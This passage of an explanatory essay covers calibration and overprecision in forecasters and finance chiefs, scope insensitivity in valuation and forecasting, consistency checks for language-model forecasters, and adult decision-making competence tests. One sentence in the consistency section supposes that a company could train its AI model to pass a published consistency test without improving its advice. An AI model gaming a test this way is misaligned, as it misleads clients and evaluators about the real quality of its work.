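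The other standard test asks for a range, such as a low and a high figure for the length of the Suez Canal in kilometres. The person chooses the low figure so that there is a 10% chance the truth is below it, and the high figure so that there is a 10% chance the truth is above it. Over many questions, 80% of the ranges should contain the truth. (For a 90% range, the chance at each end is 5%.) People whose ranges miss too often are overprecise, meaning they think they know the answer more exactly than they do. Ten questions are too few to show overprecision reliably, because even a perfectly calibrated person has about a 12% chance of capturing six or fewer answers. A person who knows nothing can also pass, by giving absurdly wide ranges for eight questions and absurdly narrow ones for the other two.

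Most people who take these tests are overconfident, but weather forecasters are a famous exception. In *Calibration of probabilities*, a review of research up to 1980, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1982) judged them quite well calibrated and noted that they usually had several years' experience of stating probabilities. Weather forecasters also get quick feedback, because they find out the next day whether it rained.

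*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) showed that forecasters who learn every outcome before making the next forecast can always expect to be well calibrated. Without this feedback, they can expect it only if they regard the events as independent. Suppose an executive gives each of ten export markets an 80% chance of growing, and all ten depend on the same trade agreement. If the agreement collapses, none of them grows and she looks badly overconfident, although 80% may have been a sensible estimate.

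### The hard-easy effect

In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported that overconfidence depends on how hard the quiz is. People were overconfident when they got fewer than about 75% of the questions right and underconfident when they got more than that right. This is called the hard-easy effect. One explanation is that people adjust their confidence too little when questions get harder or easier.

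Another explanation is that quiz writers create the effect through the questions they choose. Suppose a man judges which of two cities is larger by picking the one he has heard more about. This works for 75% of all pairs of cities, so he states 75% confidence every time. On pairs drawn at random, he is perfectly calibrated. But a psychologist who wants an interesting quiz may include many pairs in which the famous city is the smaller one. If he gets only half of that quiz right, he appears overconfident by 25 percentage points. With a quiz full of easy pairs, he gets 90% right and appears underconfident, though he judges the same way in all three cases.

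Koriat (2017) describes the objection that researchers have used too many difficult or misleading questions from almanacs. In several studies that drew questions at random from a subject, overconfidence shrank or disappeared. Sorting questions by difficulty after the test can also create some apparent overconfidence. Someone who always says she is 75% confident, and is right 75% of the time, will look overconfident on the questions she happened to get wrong.

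A quiz score depends on the questions as well as the person, so a firm comparing two advisers should at least give them the same questions, preferably drawn at random from the subject it wants advice on.

The wording of the question also affects overconfidence, at least for AI models. In the artificial world described earlier, Chen and Li found that Jev was nearly twice as overconfident with one question format as with the other. A client who saw only one of those answers would misjudge how far to discount Jev's confidence.

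### Does training carry over?

Showing people their scores is meant to correct overconfidence, but they may learn only to lower their stated confidence. This helps if the next test is equally hard, but could make them underconfident on an easier one. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that training carried over modestly to some other tasks. Kadane and Lichtenstein suggested that efforts to train people to be calibrated might be misplaced. The Good Judgment Project's training improved forecasts for months afterwards, but these were on the same kind of geopolitical question that the training was designed for.

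A large trial with business owners was even less encouraging. For *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025) worked with an American payments company to survey 6,594 of the businesses that used it. The median business had two employees. Between 2019 and 2024, the owners made 18,060 forecasts of the revenue they would receive through the company over the next three months. They usually received a bonus of at least $25 if they came within 10% of the actual figure, but only 18% of the forecasts were that close. On average, the forecasts were 16% too high. The owners also gave the lowest and highest revenue they thought possible, and 39.4% of the outcomes fell outside that range.

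They then assigned owners at random to different kinds of help. Some worked through up to ten practice forecasts for an imaginary business, and others considered several scenarios before making their forecast. Neither exercise had any measurable effect, even though the practice cases and the real task were both business forecasts. A dashboard showing the owner's recent sales raised the share of successful forecasts by about 2 percentage points, and each extra $100 of reward raised it by 0.9 points, but both gains had disappeared by the next survey. All the owners could use the dashboard at any time, and the researchers estimated that using it would have earned them about $500 an hour in survey rewards alone.

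### Finance chiefs and the stock market

Every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011, Duke University asked finance executives, mostly the finance chiefs of American companies, to predict the return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. They gave a best guess for the coming year and a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual return. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey analysed more than 13,300 of these forecasts in *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013). A question about the whole market is useful because every executive predicts the same number, and knowing their own firm well helps them little.

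The finance chiefs' ranges contained the actual return 36.3% of the time, about as poor a result as in earlier experiments, which mostly tested students. Their average range ran from −2.7% to 11.8%, a width of 14.5 points. Between 1950 and 2011, the middle 80% of one-year returns ran from −13.4% to 28.8%, a width of 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of the finance chiefs gave a range that wide. Someone who gave the historical range every quarter would have been much better calibrated than nearly all of them.

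Optimism cannot explain the misses, because returns fell below the range about as often (30.5%) as they rose above it (33.2%). Weak arithmetic is not a good explanation either. Ben-David and colleagues asked the finance chiefs how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million if the money doubled every year. Just over half came within a year of the correct answer, 20, and those who were further off did not give narrower ranges for returns.

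The unusual decade is a better objection, but it does not fully explain why the ranges missed so often. The decade included two crashes, and because everyone was forecasting the same index, one crash could make almost all of their ranges miss at once. The 13,300 forecasts cover only about ten separate years of returns. After allowing for this overlap, Ben-David and colleagues put the standard error of the 36% figure at 7.8 percentage points, which still leaves it far below 80%. Even in the calm period from June 2003 to November 2006, the ranges contained the return only 59.1% of the time. The finance chiefs widened their ranges in turbulent quarters, mainly by lowering the bottom end, but not nearly enough.

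How narrow a person's ranges are seems to be a fairly stable trait. When the same finance chiefs answered again at least a year later, the correlation between their two scores, each measured relative to the other respondents, was 0.53, and for ranges about ten-year returns it was 0.29. *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, by Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, found that finance chiefs gave wider ranges after the market had moved outside their previous one. According to a passage from the paper quoted in the trade publication Benefits Canada, the ranges widened by about 7.5 percentage points on average, but needed to widen by another 23.1 points to be well calibrated. Even the finance chiefs with the longest records never became well calibrated. A finance chief who makes a one-year forecast waits a year for a single result, while weather forecasters get hundreds of results a year.

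### Narrow ranges, investment and debt

Managers also seem to be overprecise about their own businesses, which matters more than overprecision about the stock market. In 2007 the Duke survey asked finance chiefs for the expected return on their firm's own investments, again with an 80% range. These ranges implied a standard deviation of only 5.3%, whereas public companies' returns on invested capital had varied by 36.5% in the preceding years. This evidence is weaker than the stock-market forecasts because nobody could check the individual projects. But finance chiefs who gave narrow ranges for the market also tended to give narrow ranges for their own projects, so the market question seems to reflect something about how they see their business.

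Firms whose finance chiefs gave narrower ranges also invested somewhat more and carried somewhat more debt. When a finance chief's ten-year market ranges were one standard deviation narrower than average, the firm's yearly investment was higher by 0.6% of its assets (the average was 8.7%). When the one-year ranges were narrower by the same amount, debt was higher by 1.3% of assets (the average was 22.5%). The links between one-year ranges and investment, and between ten-year ranges and debt, were in the same direction but too weak to rule out chance.

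Narrow ranges could lead to more debt. The finance chiefs thought there was a 10% chance that the market would do worse than their low figure, but it did so 30.5% of the time. Suppose one of them makes the same mistake about sales, and can pay a bank for emergency credit in case sales fall below the low figure. If the credit costs a fifth of the loss it would prevent, then under the cost-loss rule it is worth buying when the risk is above 20%. A finance chief who believes the risk is 10% will turn it down, even though it is worth buying at the actual risk of about 30%.

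Ben-David and colleagues compared firms before and after a new finance chief arrived, and found that investment rose more when the newcomer gave narrow ten-year ranges. This makes it less likely that such people simply join firms that have always invested heavily. But a board that has already decided to expand may hire a bold finance chief, and Ben-David and colleagues do not claim to have shown a cause. They also measured how much firms invested and borrowed, which is weak evidence of how good their decisions were, since some of those firms may have been right to expand.

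### Accurate forecasts and good investments

Goodman, Neamtiu and colleagues (2013), in *Management Forecast Quality and Capital Investment Decisions*, used acquisitions to measure how well managers invest. Many public companies announce what they expect to earn per share in the coming year, and the true figure soon becomes public. For each firm that bought another between 1996 and 2008, they averaged the errors in these forecasts over the previous three years. They then compared the buyer's share price movement with the market's in the three days around the announcement of the purchase.

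Investors reacted more favourably to an acquisition when the buyer had a record of accurate forecasts, though the result was only just statistically significant. The link was stronger when the two firms were in the same industry, where a manager's knowledge should be most useful. Share prices reflect what investors expect, so results after the acquisition are more informative. Buyers with accurate forecasts had better operating performance after the acquisition. They were also less likely to sell the acquired business or to write down its value, by which a company acknowledges in its accounts that it paid too much. Firms with accurate forecasts also kept their spending on buildings and equipment closer to the level that a statistical model predicted from their opportunities.

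This is some of the most direct evidence that a forecasting score can predict the quality of strategic choices. But Goodman and colleagues counted only the first acquisition a firm made in any five-year period, because firms that make many acquisitions tend to do worse with the later ones. When they included every acquisition, the result for share prices was no longer reliable, so an investor could not use it to judge a company making a series of acquisitions. Managers can also make a forecast come true without foresight, by delaying an expense or changing the accounts. The three-year average and the use of audited annual earnings reduce this problem but do not remove it.

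Official surveys allow a broader comparison that includes private firms. In 2017 and 2020, Britain's Office for National Statistics asked firms to forecast their own sales and the country's economic output (GDP). *Do Well Managed Firms Make Better Forecasts?* (Bloom, Kawakubo and colleagues, 2025) linked data on more than 20,000 firms to what happened later. Firms that made larger errors about their own sales later had lower employment and profit growth and were more likely to close. More productive firms made smaller errors.

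Better-managed firms also forecast more accurately, as measured by 12 questions about how they monitored performance, set targets and rewarded staff. The average error in forecasting sales growth was 17.4 percentage points, and errors were about 3.5 points smaller at firms near the top of the management scale than at those near the bottom. Better-managed firms were also more certain about their forecasts, and in their case greater confidence went with greater accuracy. The associated difference in later employment growth was small, at about a third of a percentage point.

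A firm's forecasts can also be inconsistent with one another. Finance chiefs usually begin a plan with a sales forecast and then predict costs and other items. *The Coherence Side of Rationality* (2026) describes a test of whether these forecasts are consistent with the connections between the items, and 55% of finance chiefs in the Duke survey failed it. Firms with incoherent forecasts performed worse, according to an earlier summary of the paper. Firms performed worst when their finance chiefs extrapolated past growth in capital and ignored output and labour. Incoherence, like overprecision, was associated with higher debt, but unlike overprecision it was associated with lower investment, so the two tests evidently detect different weaknesses.

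### Are good firms just easier to forecast?

A water company can predict next year's sales much more accurately than a fashion label can. If steady businesses are also more likely to survive, forecast accuracy and success will be correlated even if the water company's managers have no special skill. Goodman and colleagues tried to account for this by controlling for how much each firm's earnings and share price had varied, and for how accurately outside analysts had predicted its earnings. Analysts are a useful comparison because they forecast the same business, with the same difficulty, but do not run it.

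Bad luck can also produce the link. Suppose a firm expects its sales to grow by 5%, and then its factory burns down. Sales fall by 40%, so the forecast is off by 45 percentage points, and the firm is more likely to close. The fire caused both the error and the higher risk of closure, and no forecaster could have prevented either. This is a serious problem for any study that compares a firm's errors about its own sales with its later performance.

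The British firms' forecasts of GDP avoid much of this problem, because every firm was predicting the same number, however steady its own business was. Firms with less accurate GDP forecasts still had lower employment growth and were more likely to close, although there was no clear link with profit growth. Better-managed firms were slightly more accurate about GDP as well. Easier forecasting conditions therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

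Tanaka, Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Firm performance and macro forecast accuracy*, studied 25 years of GDP forecasts from more than 1,000 large Japanese firms. They compared each firm with itself in other years, which removes any lasting difference between good and bad firms. According to VoxEU's *Macroeconomic beliefs and firm performance*, profits were about 8% lower when the forecast error was one percentage point larger. Profits were lower both when forecasts were too pessimistic and when they were too optimistic. This is what one would expect if firms hire and invest based on their forecasts and then have too much or too little capacity. But a firm that has just lost its biggest customer might become too pessimistic about the whole economy, and then the lost customer would explain the low profits.

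Good management is harder to rule out as a common cause. A well-run firm has up-to-date accounts and people who read them, which should improve both its forecasts and its profits. Bloom and colleagues found that the link between management and accuracy remained after they controlled for productivity and managers' education. They acknowledge that their results are correlations, yet conclude that well-managed firms make better forecasts "and as a consequence better business decisions". Their data don't establish that better forecasts led to better decisions, because the researchers did not observe the decisions.

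An investor choosing between two firms can use forecast accuracy as a sign of good management without knowing whether accuracy itself improves results, but a firm considering forecasting lessons needs to know that better forecasts would improve its results. The trial with American business owners could in principle have tested this, because it assigned help at random. But the help improved accuracy too little, and for too short a time, to show much about how better forecasts affect a business.

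### Accuracy and profit in simulations

In a simulation, researchers can see every forecast, decision and result. In *Using Forecasting Accuracy as a Measure of Success in Business Simulations*, Teach (1989) had 29 student teams run competing soft-drink companies for 12 simulated months and predict their own market shares, sales, cash flow and profits. Teach ranked the teams within each of six competitions by total profit and by forecast accuracy, giving more weight to recent forecasts. The two ranks matched for 21 of the 29 teams, and in five of the six competitions the most accurate team also made the most money.

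That is a much closer match than anyone has found among real firms, but the teams were predicting the results of their own decisions. A team with a comfortable lead can keep its prices steady and easily predict next month's sales, while one losing money may keep changing its plans. Teach also measured errors relative to the actual figures, so a team with almost no profit could score badly for a small miss. In the fifth month, none of the six most accurate teams had the highest profit.

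Robette (2023), in *Does Improved Forecast Accuracy Translate to Business Value?*, asked whether better forecasts would make a business more money. He used augmented data from the M5 competition, a contest to forecast retail sales, and simulated the orders that shops place to restock their shelves. He measured the accuracy of each forecast and the costs and revenues of the orders that followed. Better accuracy did not guarantee better financial results, and in the worst cases it made them worse.

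A more accurate forecast can lead to a more costly decision. Suppose a shop loses $4 for every carton of milk it is short and $1 for every carton it throws away. One forecast predicts sales of 110 cartons, another predicts 95, and customers want 100. The second forecast is closer. But if the shop orders the amount forecast, the first leaves it with 10 spare cartons, which costs $10, and the second leaves it 5 cartons short, which costs $20.

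A sensible manager would order more than the predicted amount. An extra carton is worth ordering as long as the chance of selling it is above 20%, since it saves 4 if a customer wants it and wastes 1 if nobody does. The manager should keep adding cartons until there is only a 20% chance that customers will want more. To find that point, she needs a well-calibrated range as well as a good best guess. If her range is too narrow, as the finance chiefs' ranges were, she will order too little milk even when her best guess is right on average.

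## Tests of scope insensitivity in valuation and forecasting

A test of scope insensitivity checks whether people give nearly the same answer when a quantity that should matter, such as a number of lives or a span of time, changes greatly. Unlike a calibration test, it doesn't need a correct answer, such as the length of a canal or next year's stock-market return. The best-known example involves birds harmed by oil.

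### The bird experiment

After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Exxon expected the authorities to put a price on the damage with contingent valuation, which means surveying people about what they would pay for something that isn't sold in any market. Exxon hired economists to examine whether the method worked. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment with 1,205 shoppers at two malls in Georgia.

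The shoppers read that migratory waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil, and that a federal rule could make the owners cover the ponds with wire nets. Oil companies would pass on the cost through higher prices. The questionnaire then asked for the most the household would pay each year. About 400 people read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 400 read 20,000, and the rest read 200,000. Each version also gave the number as a share of the region's 8.5 million waterfowl.

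| Birds saved each year | Share of population, as described | Average payment | Median payment | Average per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | much less than 1% | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | less than 1% | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | about 2% | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

The differences between the groups were no larger than chance would produce. These figures leave out 29% of the answers, mostly from people who gave no number or who wrote $0 as a protest against the question. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. In 1993 an expert panel advising the US government cited the study and recommended requiring such surveys to show that people would pay more for a larger benefit.

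### Picturing one bird

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argue that people asked what they would pay to save birds imagine a typical case, perhaps an exhausted bird soaked in black oil. Their feelings about that image largely determine how much they offer. Since 200,000 birds bring to mind much the same image as 2,000, the number has little effect. Kahneman and his co-authors see the same habit in people who look back on a painful medical procedure and largely ignore how long it lasted.

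People pay attention to quantity when they judge several cases that differ in it, but they tend to add its effect to their valuation instead of multiplying by it. Kahneman and Ritov asked people how much they would give to restore various species, some much better loved than others, after declines of different sizes. A larger decline raised contributions by about the same dollar amount for every species. If people had multiplied the number of animals by how much they cared about each one, the increase would have been larger for the species they loved most.

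### The economists' reply

Many economists who used these surveys blamed the bird study itself. Carson's *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997) lists more than 30 studies in which separate groups valued different amounts of a good and gave reliably different answers. The goods included hunting trips, shorter hospital waiting times and the survival of sea turtles. The paper also reports 616 comparisons between survey values and values that economists inferred from people's behaviour, such as how far they travelled to a park. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.98. This is good evidence that survey answers track behaviour, but only for things people use, and few of the Georgia shoppers in the bird study would ever have visited the oil ponds.

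Carson objects that shoppers in the bird study filled in the questionnaire by themselves in about ten minutes, and that a few enormous answers distorted the averages. When he analysed the data without the highest and lowest 10% of answers, people offered about $8.50 more for each extra percent of the bird population saved. This effect is statistically reliable but small, adding less than $20 to a payment of about $47 when the number of birds rises a hundredfold. Carson concedes that the study is probably evidence of insensitivity.

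David Schkade and John Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. The three groups offered $84, $62 and $122 on average. Without the two largest answers, the averages are $54, $62 and $88, which is the expected order. With about 29 people in each group, a single answer of $1,200 can reverse the result, but researchers who drop answers after seeing them can also get the pattern they hoped for.

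Much of the disagreement is about what counts as passing a scope test. Kahneman and colleagues cite a drinking-water survey that Carson helped to describe, in which people offered $3.78 to remove a small risk of death and $15.23 to remove one about 600 times as large. The result meets Carson's standard, which is that people should pay more to remove a larger risk. Kahneman and colleagues think the fourfold increase is far too small for standard economics to explain.

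### How much more should people pay?

If every bird were worth the same, the group that could save 200,000 should have offered a hundred times as much as the group that could save 2,000, or about $8,000 a year. Few households could afford that, and people can reasonably value the last bird less than the first. Someone who sets aside $80 a year for good causes might offer all of it to save either number of birds.

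People can value a further increase less than earlier ones. In a survey about Mono Lake in California, people put a high value on a first rise in the water level and a higher value on a second, but little on a third, which would have toppled many of the lake's famous limestone towers. Carson therefore argues that economists can usually predict the direction of the response but not its size.

The economist Peter Diamond proposed a stricter rule. Apart from a small correction for the money already spent, the value of two parts together should equal the value of the first part plus the value of the second to someone who already has the first. Suppose a household would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000. Its answers add up only if, once the first 2,000 were safe, it would pay $8 rather than another $80 to save the other 198,000. The Georgia shoppers never said what they would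 pay to save more birds once the first group was safe, so anyone who applies Diamond's rule to them has to make an assumption about that amount. Critics showed that Diamond's calculation treated saving birds from oil as no different from adding the same number of birds to the population.

Kahneman and colleagues reply that the sums are too small for household budgets to matter much. They also doubt that cleaning a few lakes satisfies people's wish for clean lakes. A better explanation for why the answers barely change with scope seems to be that households have a fixed sum for good causes. But in that case the survey measures the size of that sum and very little of the value the household places on birds. Carson would accept this, provided the household would really pay.

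A company usually has fewer such excuses. If a better valve prevents 2,000 breakdowns instead of 20, and each breakdown costs $500, the valve is worth a hundred times as much. A manager who would pay about the same in both cases has made a mistake.

### Assad's fall in three months or six

Scope insensitivity is also harder to excuse in probabilities than in charitable donations. If Bashar al-Assad lost power within three months, he would also have lost it within six, so the six-month probability can't be lower than the three-month one. In the Good Judgment Project, Mellers and Tetlock tested forecasters' sensitivity to scope by varying the time span instead of the number of birds. Early in the Syrian civil war, they asked one random group of forecasters how likely Assad's regime was to fall in the next three months and another group how likely it was to fall in the next six. They did the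 same with superforecasters. Kahneman predicted that people would weigh the reasons for and against a fall and ignore the time span.

Ordinary forecasters gave average probabilities of 40% for three months and 41% for six. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%.

To see what the longer forecast might have been, suppose the risk is the same every month. The regime survives six months only if it survives three months and then another three, so

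P(six months) = 1 − (1 − P(three months))²

A 40% risk over three months leaves a 60% chance of survival. If the risk stays the same for the next three months, the chance of surviving all six is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. The six-month risk is therefore 64%, well above the ordinary forecasters' estimate of 41%. By the same calculation, a 15% risk over three months implies about 28% over six, which is close to the superforecasters' estimate of 24%.

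But the risk need not be constant. A regime may be most vulnerable during a rebel offensive and safer once it has survived, or most of the danger may come from an election in month five. The risk that the answers imply for the second three months is more revealing. The superforecasters' answers imply that a regime that survived the first three months had about an 11% chance of falling in the next three, down from 15%, which is sensible. The ordinary forecasters' averages imply a drop from 40% to less than 2%, and it is hard to see why anyone would expect that in the middle of a civil war.

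Disagreement within a group can also make its average answers look less sensitive to scope than its members are. Suppose half of a group puts the three-month risk at 10% and the other half puts it at 70%, for an average of 40%. With constant monthly risks, their six-month answers would be 19% and 91%, which average 55% instead of 64%. The disagreement would have to be extreme to produce a six-month average of 41%. The Assad question was also an unusually bad case. On the other questions in these studies, ordinary forecasters did respond to scope, but too little.

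Mellers and colleagues list sensitivity to scope among the skills that superforecasters acquired, and say it covered regions and quantities as well as time. They describe sensitivity in forecasts, and did not test whether the same people would pay sensible amounts to save birds or insure a factory.

### Testing forecasts that nobody can score yet

A scope test is most useful when an accuracy score would take decades or depend on one event. Suppose a client asks two advisers about the risk of a nuclear war. The first says 4% over ten years and 10% over 25. If the yearly risk is constant, 4% over ten years implies about 10% over 25, so these answers are consistent. The second says 15% and 18%, but on the same assumption 15% over ten years implies about 33% over 25. The client can notice the mismatch the same day, while scoring the longer forecast for accuracy could take 25 years.

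The calculation does not prove that the second adviser is confused, since she may think that most of the danger lies in the next few years, perhaps because of a crisis she expects to pass. But the client can ask her to explain, and an adviser who had not thought about the difference between 10 and 25 years would have trouble answering.

People who see both versions of a question usually notice the point of the test and adjust their second answer, so researchers give each version to a different group. This shows whether a group is insensitive to scope but not which of its members are, a serious limitation for anyone choosing an adviser. Language models are easier to test because a researcher can give the same model each version in a fresh conversation, where it has no memory of the other.

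### Are coherent forecasters more accurate?

In people, the link between coherence and accuracy is mostly weak, although superforecasters did at least as well as others on the coherence problems that Mellers and colleagues gave them. In one problem, a woman's breast-cancer screening test comes back positive. In her group, 1% of women have cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. Out of 1,000 women, about 8 with cancer and 95 without it test positive, so her chance of having cancer is about 8%. The ordinary forecasters in this comparison had received no probability training and had worked alone, so practice may explain some of the superforecasters' advantage.

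The evidence is stronger for language models. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed ten rules when answering sets of related questions. One rule is that the probabilities of an event happening and not happening must add up to 100%. Another is that the probability of two events both happening must equal the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first.

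They measured each violation by the profit a clever bettor could be sure of making from it. If a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, a bettor can sell it a $1 bet on each for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. Paleka and colleagues used a more elaborate betting market, in which the sure profit from probabilities p for an event and r for its opposite is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r))

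The measure is zero when p and r add up to 1. It is about 0.01 for 50% and 60%, which is the threshold for counting an answer as a failure, and about 0.06 for 89% and 1%, even though both pairs miss 100% by ten points. The second error is worse because 89% implies 11% for the opposite outcome, or odds of about 8 to 1 against, while the 1% forecast puts them at 99 to 1 against.

Paleka and colleagues then compared consistency with Brier scores on questions about events in mid-2024, after the models' training data ended. More consistent models were more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules, including the one about conditional probabilities, but weak for others. They excluded any model that did worse than always answering 50%. The correlations are across models, and a stronger model is probably both more consistent and more accurate, so a high correlation does not mean that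 a consistent answer to a particular question is likely to be right. In Chen and Li's artificial worlds, described earlier, the far more consistent of the two models was less accurate.

Making a model more consistent did not make it more accurate either. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked itself related questions and adjusted its answers until a bettor could no longer profit from inconsistencies between them. It became more consistent on the rules they built it to satisfy, but not on other rules, and its Brier score did not improve. A company that sells AI advice could therefore train its model to pass a published consistency test without improving the advice. Paleka and colleagues have also released 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve in 2028, which will show whether the link between consistency and accuracy holds over several years.

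None of their ten rules is a full test of scope. Under the closest one, if one event implies another, the second must be at least as probable. A model that gave Assad's fall a 41% chance within three months and 40% within six would break this rule, but the ordinary forecasters' answers of 40% and 41% would pass.

Direct tests of scope insensitivity in language models are scarce. The nearest recent evidence is on whether the context of a choice affects what a model chooses. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports that more capable models are not consistently less sensitive to context, though they might be expected to be if people's sensitivity comes from limited attention. The two largest Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the two smallest, but the largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive as the smallest. Letting models reason before answering did not reliably reduce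 the effect either. These are small open models, and context is not the same as scope, so the results are weak evidence of how the best current models would answer the bird question. A fair test of those models would also need a new story, because they were probably trained on descriptions of the bird experiment.

### Coherent and wrong

A forecaster can pass every scope test and still be badly wrong. Suppose an analyst believes that each of 50 shaky governments has a 20% chance of falling in any given month. She puts the risk for each at 49% over three months, 74% over six and 93% over a year. These forecasts are consistent with one another and rise with time exactly as they should, but they imply that about 47 of the governments will fall within a year. If only three fall, her forecasts were all far too high. A colleague who believed the monthly risk was 0.5% would have forecast 1.5%, 3%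 and 6% over the same periods. He would have passed the same tests, and his one-year forecast would have matched the outcome of three in 50.

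## Tests of decision-making competence and people's life outcomes

Calibration and coherence tests each cover one part of judgment. In 2007 Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff combined several such tests into one paper-and-pencil battery, called Adult Decision-Making Competence, and checked whether people who did well on it had avoided more common misfortunes. They tested 360 people from Pittsburgh aged 18 to 88, recruited through social-service and other community organisations. About three-quarters were women, and 40% had at least a bachelor's degree.

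### The seven tasks

According to *The Network Structure of Decision-Making Competence in Chinese Adults*, the battery covers four skills: judging how likely events are, judging how much outcomes are worth, combining these judgments into a choice, and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. The table lists the seven original tasks. Internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) is close to 1 when people who do well on some of a task's items also do well on the rest. The last column comes from a later study that tested the same people at ages 19 and 30.

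| Task | What earns a high score | Internal consistency, 2007 | Correlation between ages 19 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to framing | Rating options the same way whether the wording stresses gains or losses | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| Resistance to sunk costs | Ignoring money or effort that is already lost | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| Applying decision rules | Picking the option that a given rule selects | 0.73 | 0.55 |
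| Consistency in risk perception | Giving probabilities that fit together | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| Recognising social norms | Estimating how many of one's peers would sometimes excuse stealing and other bad behaviour | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| Under/overconfidence | Having an average confidence close to one's share of right answers | 0.77 | −0.03 |
| Path independence | Choosing the same way whether a gamble has one stage or two | dropped | dropped |

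The researchers dropped path independence because the task had low reliability and validity, so the overall score is the average of the other six.

*Decision-Making Competence* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2020) includes an item on decision rules in which Lisa wants the DVD player with the highest average rating across its features. The five players cost the same. Player C is rated 5 for picture, 4 for sound, 3 for programming and 1 for reliability, an average of 3.25. Player E is rated 4, 4, 2 and 4, an average of 3.5. This is the highest of the five, so E is the right answer. Because the item supplies the rule, it tests whether people can apply a rule accurately, but not whether they would have chosen a sensible one.

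In a sunk-cost item, a buyer has paid a nonrefundable $100 towards a $200 gold ring and still owes $100. A new shop across the street then offers the same ring for $90. People say on a scale of 1 to 6 whether they would keep paying the old shop or buy from the new one, and those most likely to switch get the top score. A firm that has spent millions on a half-built factory faces the same kind of choice when it could buy a finished one for less than it would cost to complete its own.

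The six tasks are only loosely related. In *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018), the average correlation between two tasks was 0.15 among 214 people aged 30. The overall score had an internal consistency of 0.83 in the 2007 sample, but the researchers calculated that figure from the consistency of the separate tasks. If each task score is treated as one question on a single test, an average correlation of 0.15 gives an internal consistency of only about 0.51. The weak correlations don't matter much if the battery is a checklist of useful skills, which can have little to do with each other, but they matter more if it is supposed to measure one general ability. Parker and colleagues think there is a case for either view, and describe their own support for a general ability as modest.

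### Counting avoidable misfortunes

To measure how people's decisions had turned out, the three researchers wrote the Decision Outcomes Inventory. It covers 41 bad outcomes over the previous ten years, from sunburn blisters to bankruptcy. For 35 of them, a filter question is used first to establish whether the person could have suffered the outcome. Someone who has not taken a plane, for example, gets no credit for never missing a flight.

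The simplest score is the share of possible misfortunes that a person suffered. For example, a woman who travels, drives and owns a house might have suffered 8 of 40 possible misfortunes, while a man with a quieter life might have suffered 6 of 20. She has had more misfortunes but scores better, with 20% against his 30%. Another version gives more weight to rarer outcomes, on the assumption that they are worse, and the two versions agree closely.

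People who did better on the battery reported fewer misfortunes. The correlation was 0.29, according to UBC Sauder's summary of the test, *Adult - Decision Making Competence*. Differences in competence scores therefore account for about 8% of the variation in outcomes (0.29 squared). If both scores follow bell curves, the person with the higher competence score would report fewer misfortunes in about 59% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues report that the link remained after they controlled for abstract reasoning, reading comprehension, social background and demographics.

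The same three researchers later looked at each misfortune separately in *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* (2015). Of the 41 outcomes, 33 were less common in the half of the sample with higher competence scores, and most of these differences were statistically significant. Two significant differences went the other way, with high scorers more likely to have owed over $5,000 on a credit card and to have got lost while driving. The researchers found these exceptions puzzling. One possible reason for the debt result is that banks give larger credit limits to people with higher incomes, and the filter question only asks whether someone has had a card.

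Younger and poorer people also reported more misfortunes. After the researchers controlled for age and social background, the outcomes that seemed most closely tied to competence were eviction, quitting a job after a week, suspension from school, five or more speeding tickets, and foreclosure. But the researchers inferred each person's social background from the organisation that helped recruit them. This measure is too crude to remove the whole effect of poverty, which had a correlation of −0.52 with competence scores. Some of the remaining link between competence and eviction may reflect how much money people had.

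### Eleven years later

Participants in a long-running study of drug abuse took a youth version of the battery at age 19 and the adult version at 30. For the 146 people who took both, the correlation between the overall scores was 0.50, or 0.33 after controlling for cognitive ability. This is considerable stability over eleven years, though much of it came from the task on applying decision rules. Without that task, the correlation fell from 0.50 to 0.35.

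On the confidence task, the gap between people's confidence and their knowledge showed no stability from age 19 to 30, although people who were more knowledgeable or more confident at 19 tended to remain so. The gap between the two averages is often small, so small changes in either can easily alter who has the larger gap. The questions also changed between the two versions of the task.

People who scored higher on tests of decision-making competence at age 19 tended to be less delinquent, have fewer sexual partners and use less cannabis. The correlation with delinquency was −0.33, but it fell to −0.14 after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability. For scores at age 30, most of the links were too weak to rule out chance after the same adjustment.

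Many of these outcomes also came before the test. Mothers had reported on delinquency when their children were 14, so the correlation cannot show that good decision makers later stayed out of trouble. Cannabis and alcohol use at 22 were among the few outcomes measured afterwards. The correlation between scores at 19 and cannabis use was −0.15, and it fell to a statistically insignificant −0.07 after controlling for ability. High scorers drank slightly more alcohol. These results are weak evidence that scores predict later outcomes, and much less impressive than the figure of 0.29 for past misfortunes.

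### Is it just intelligence?

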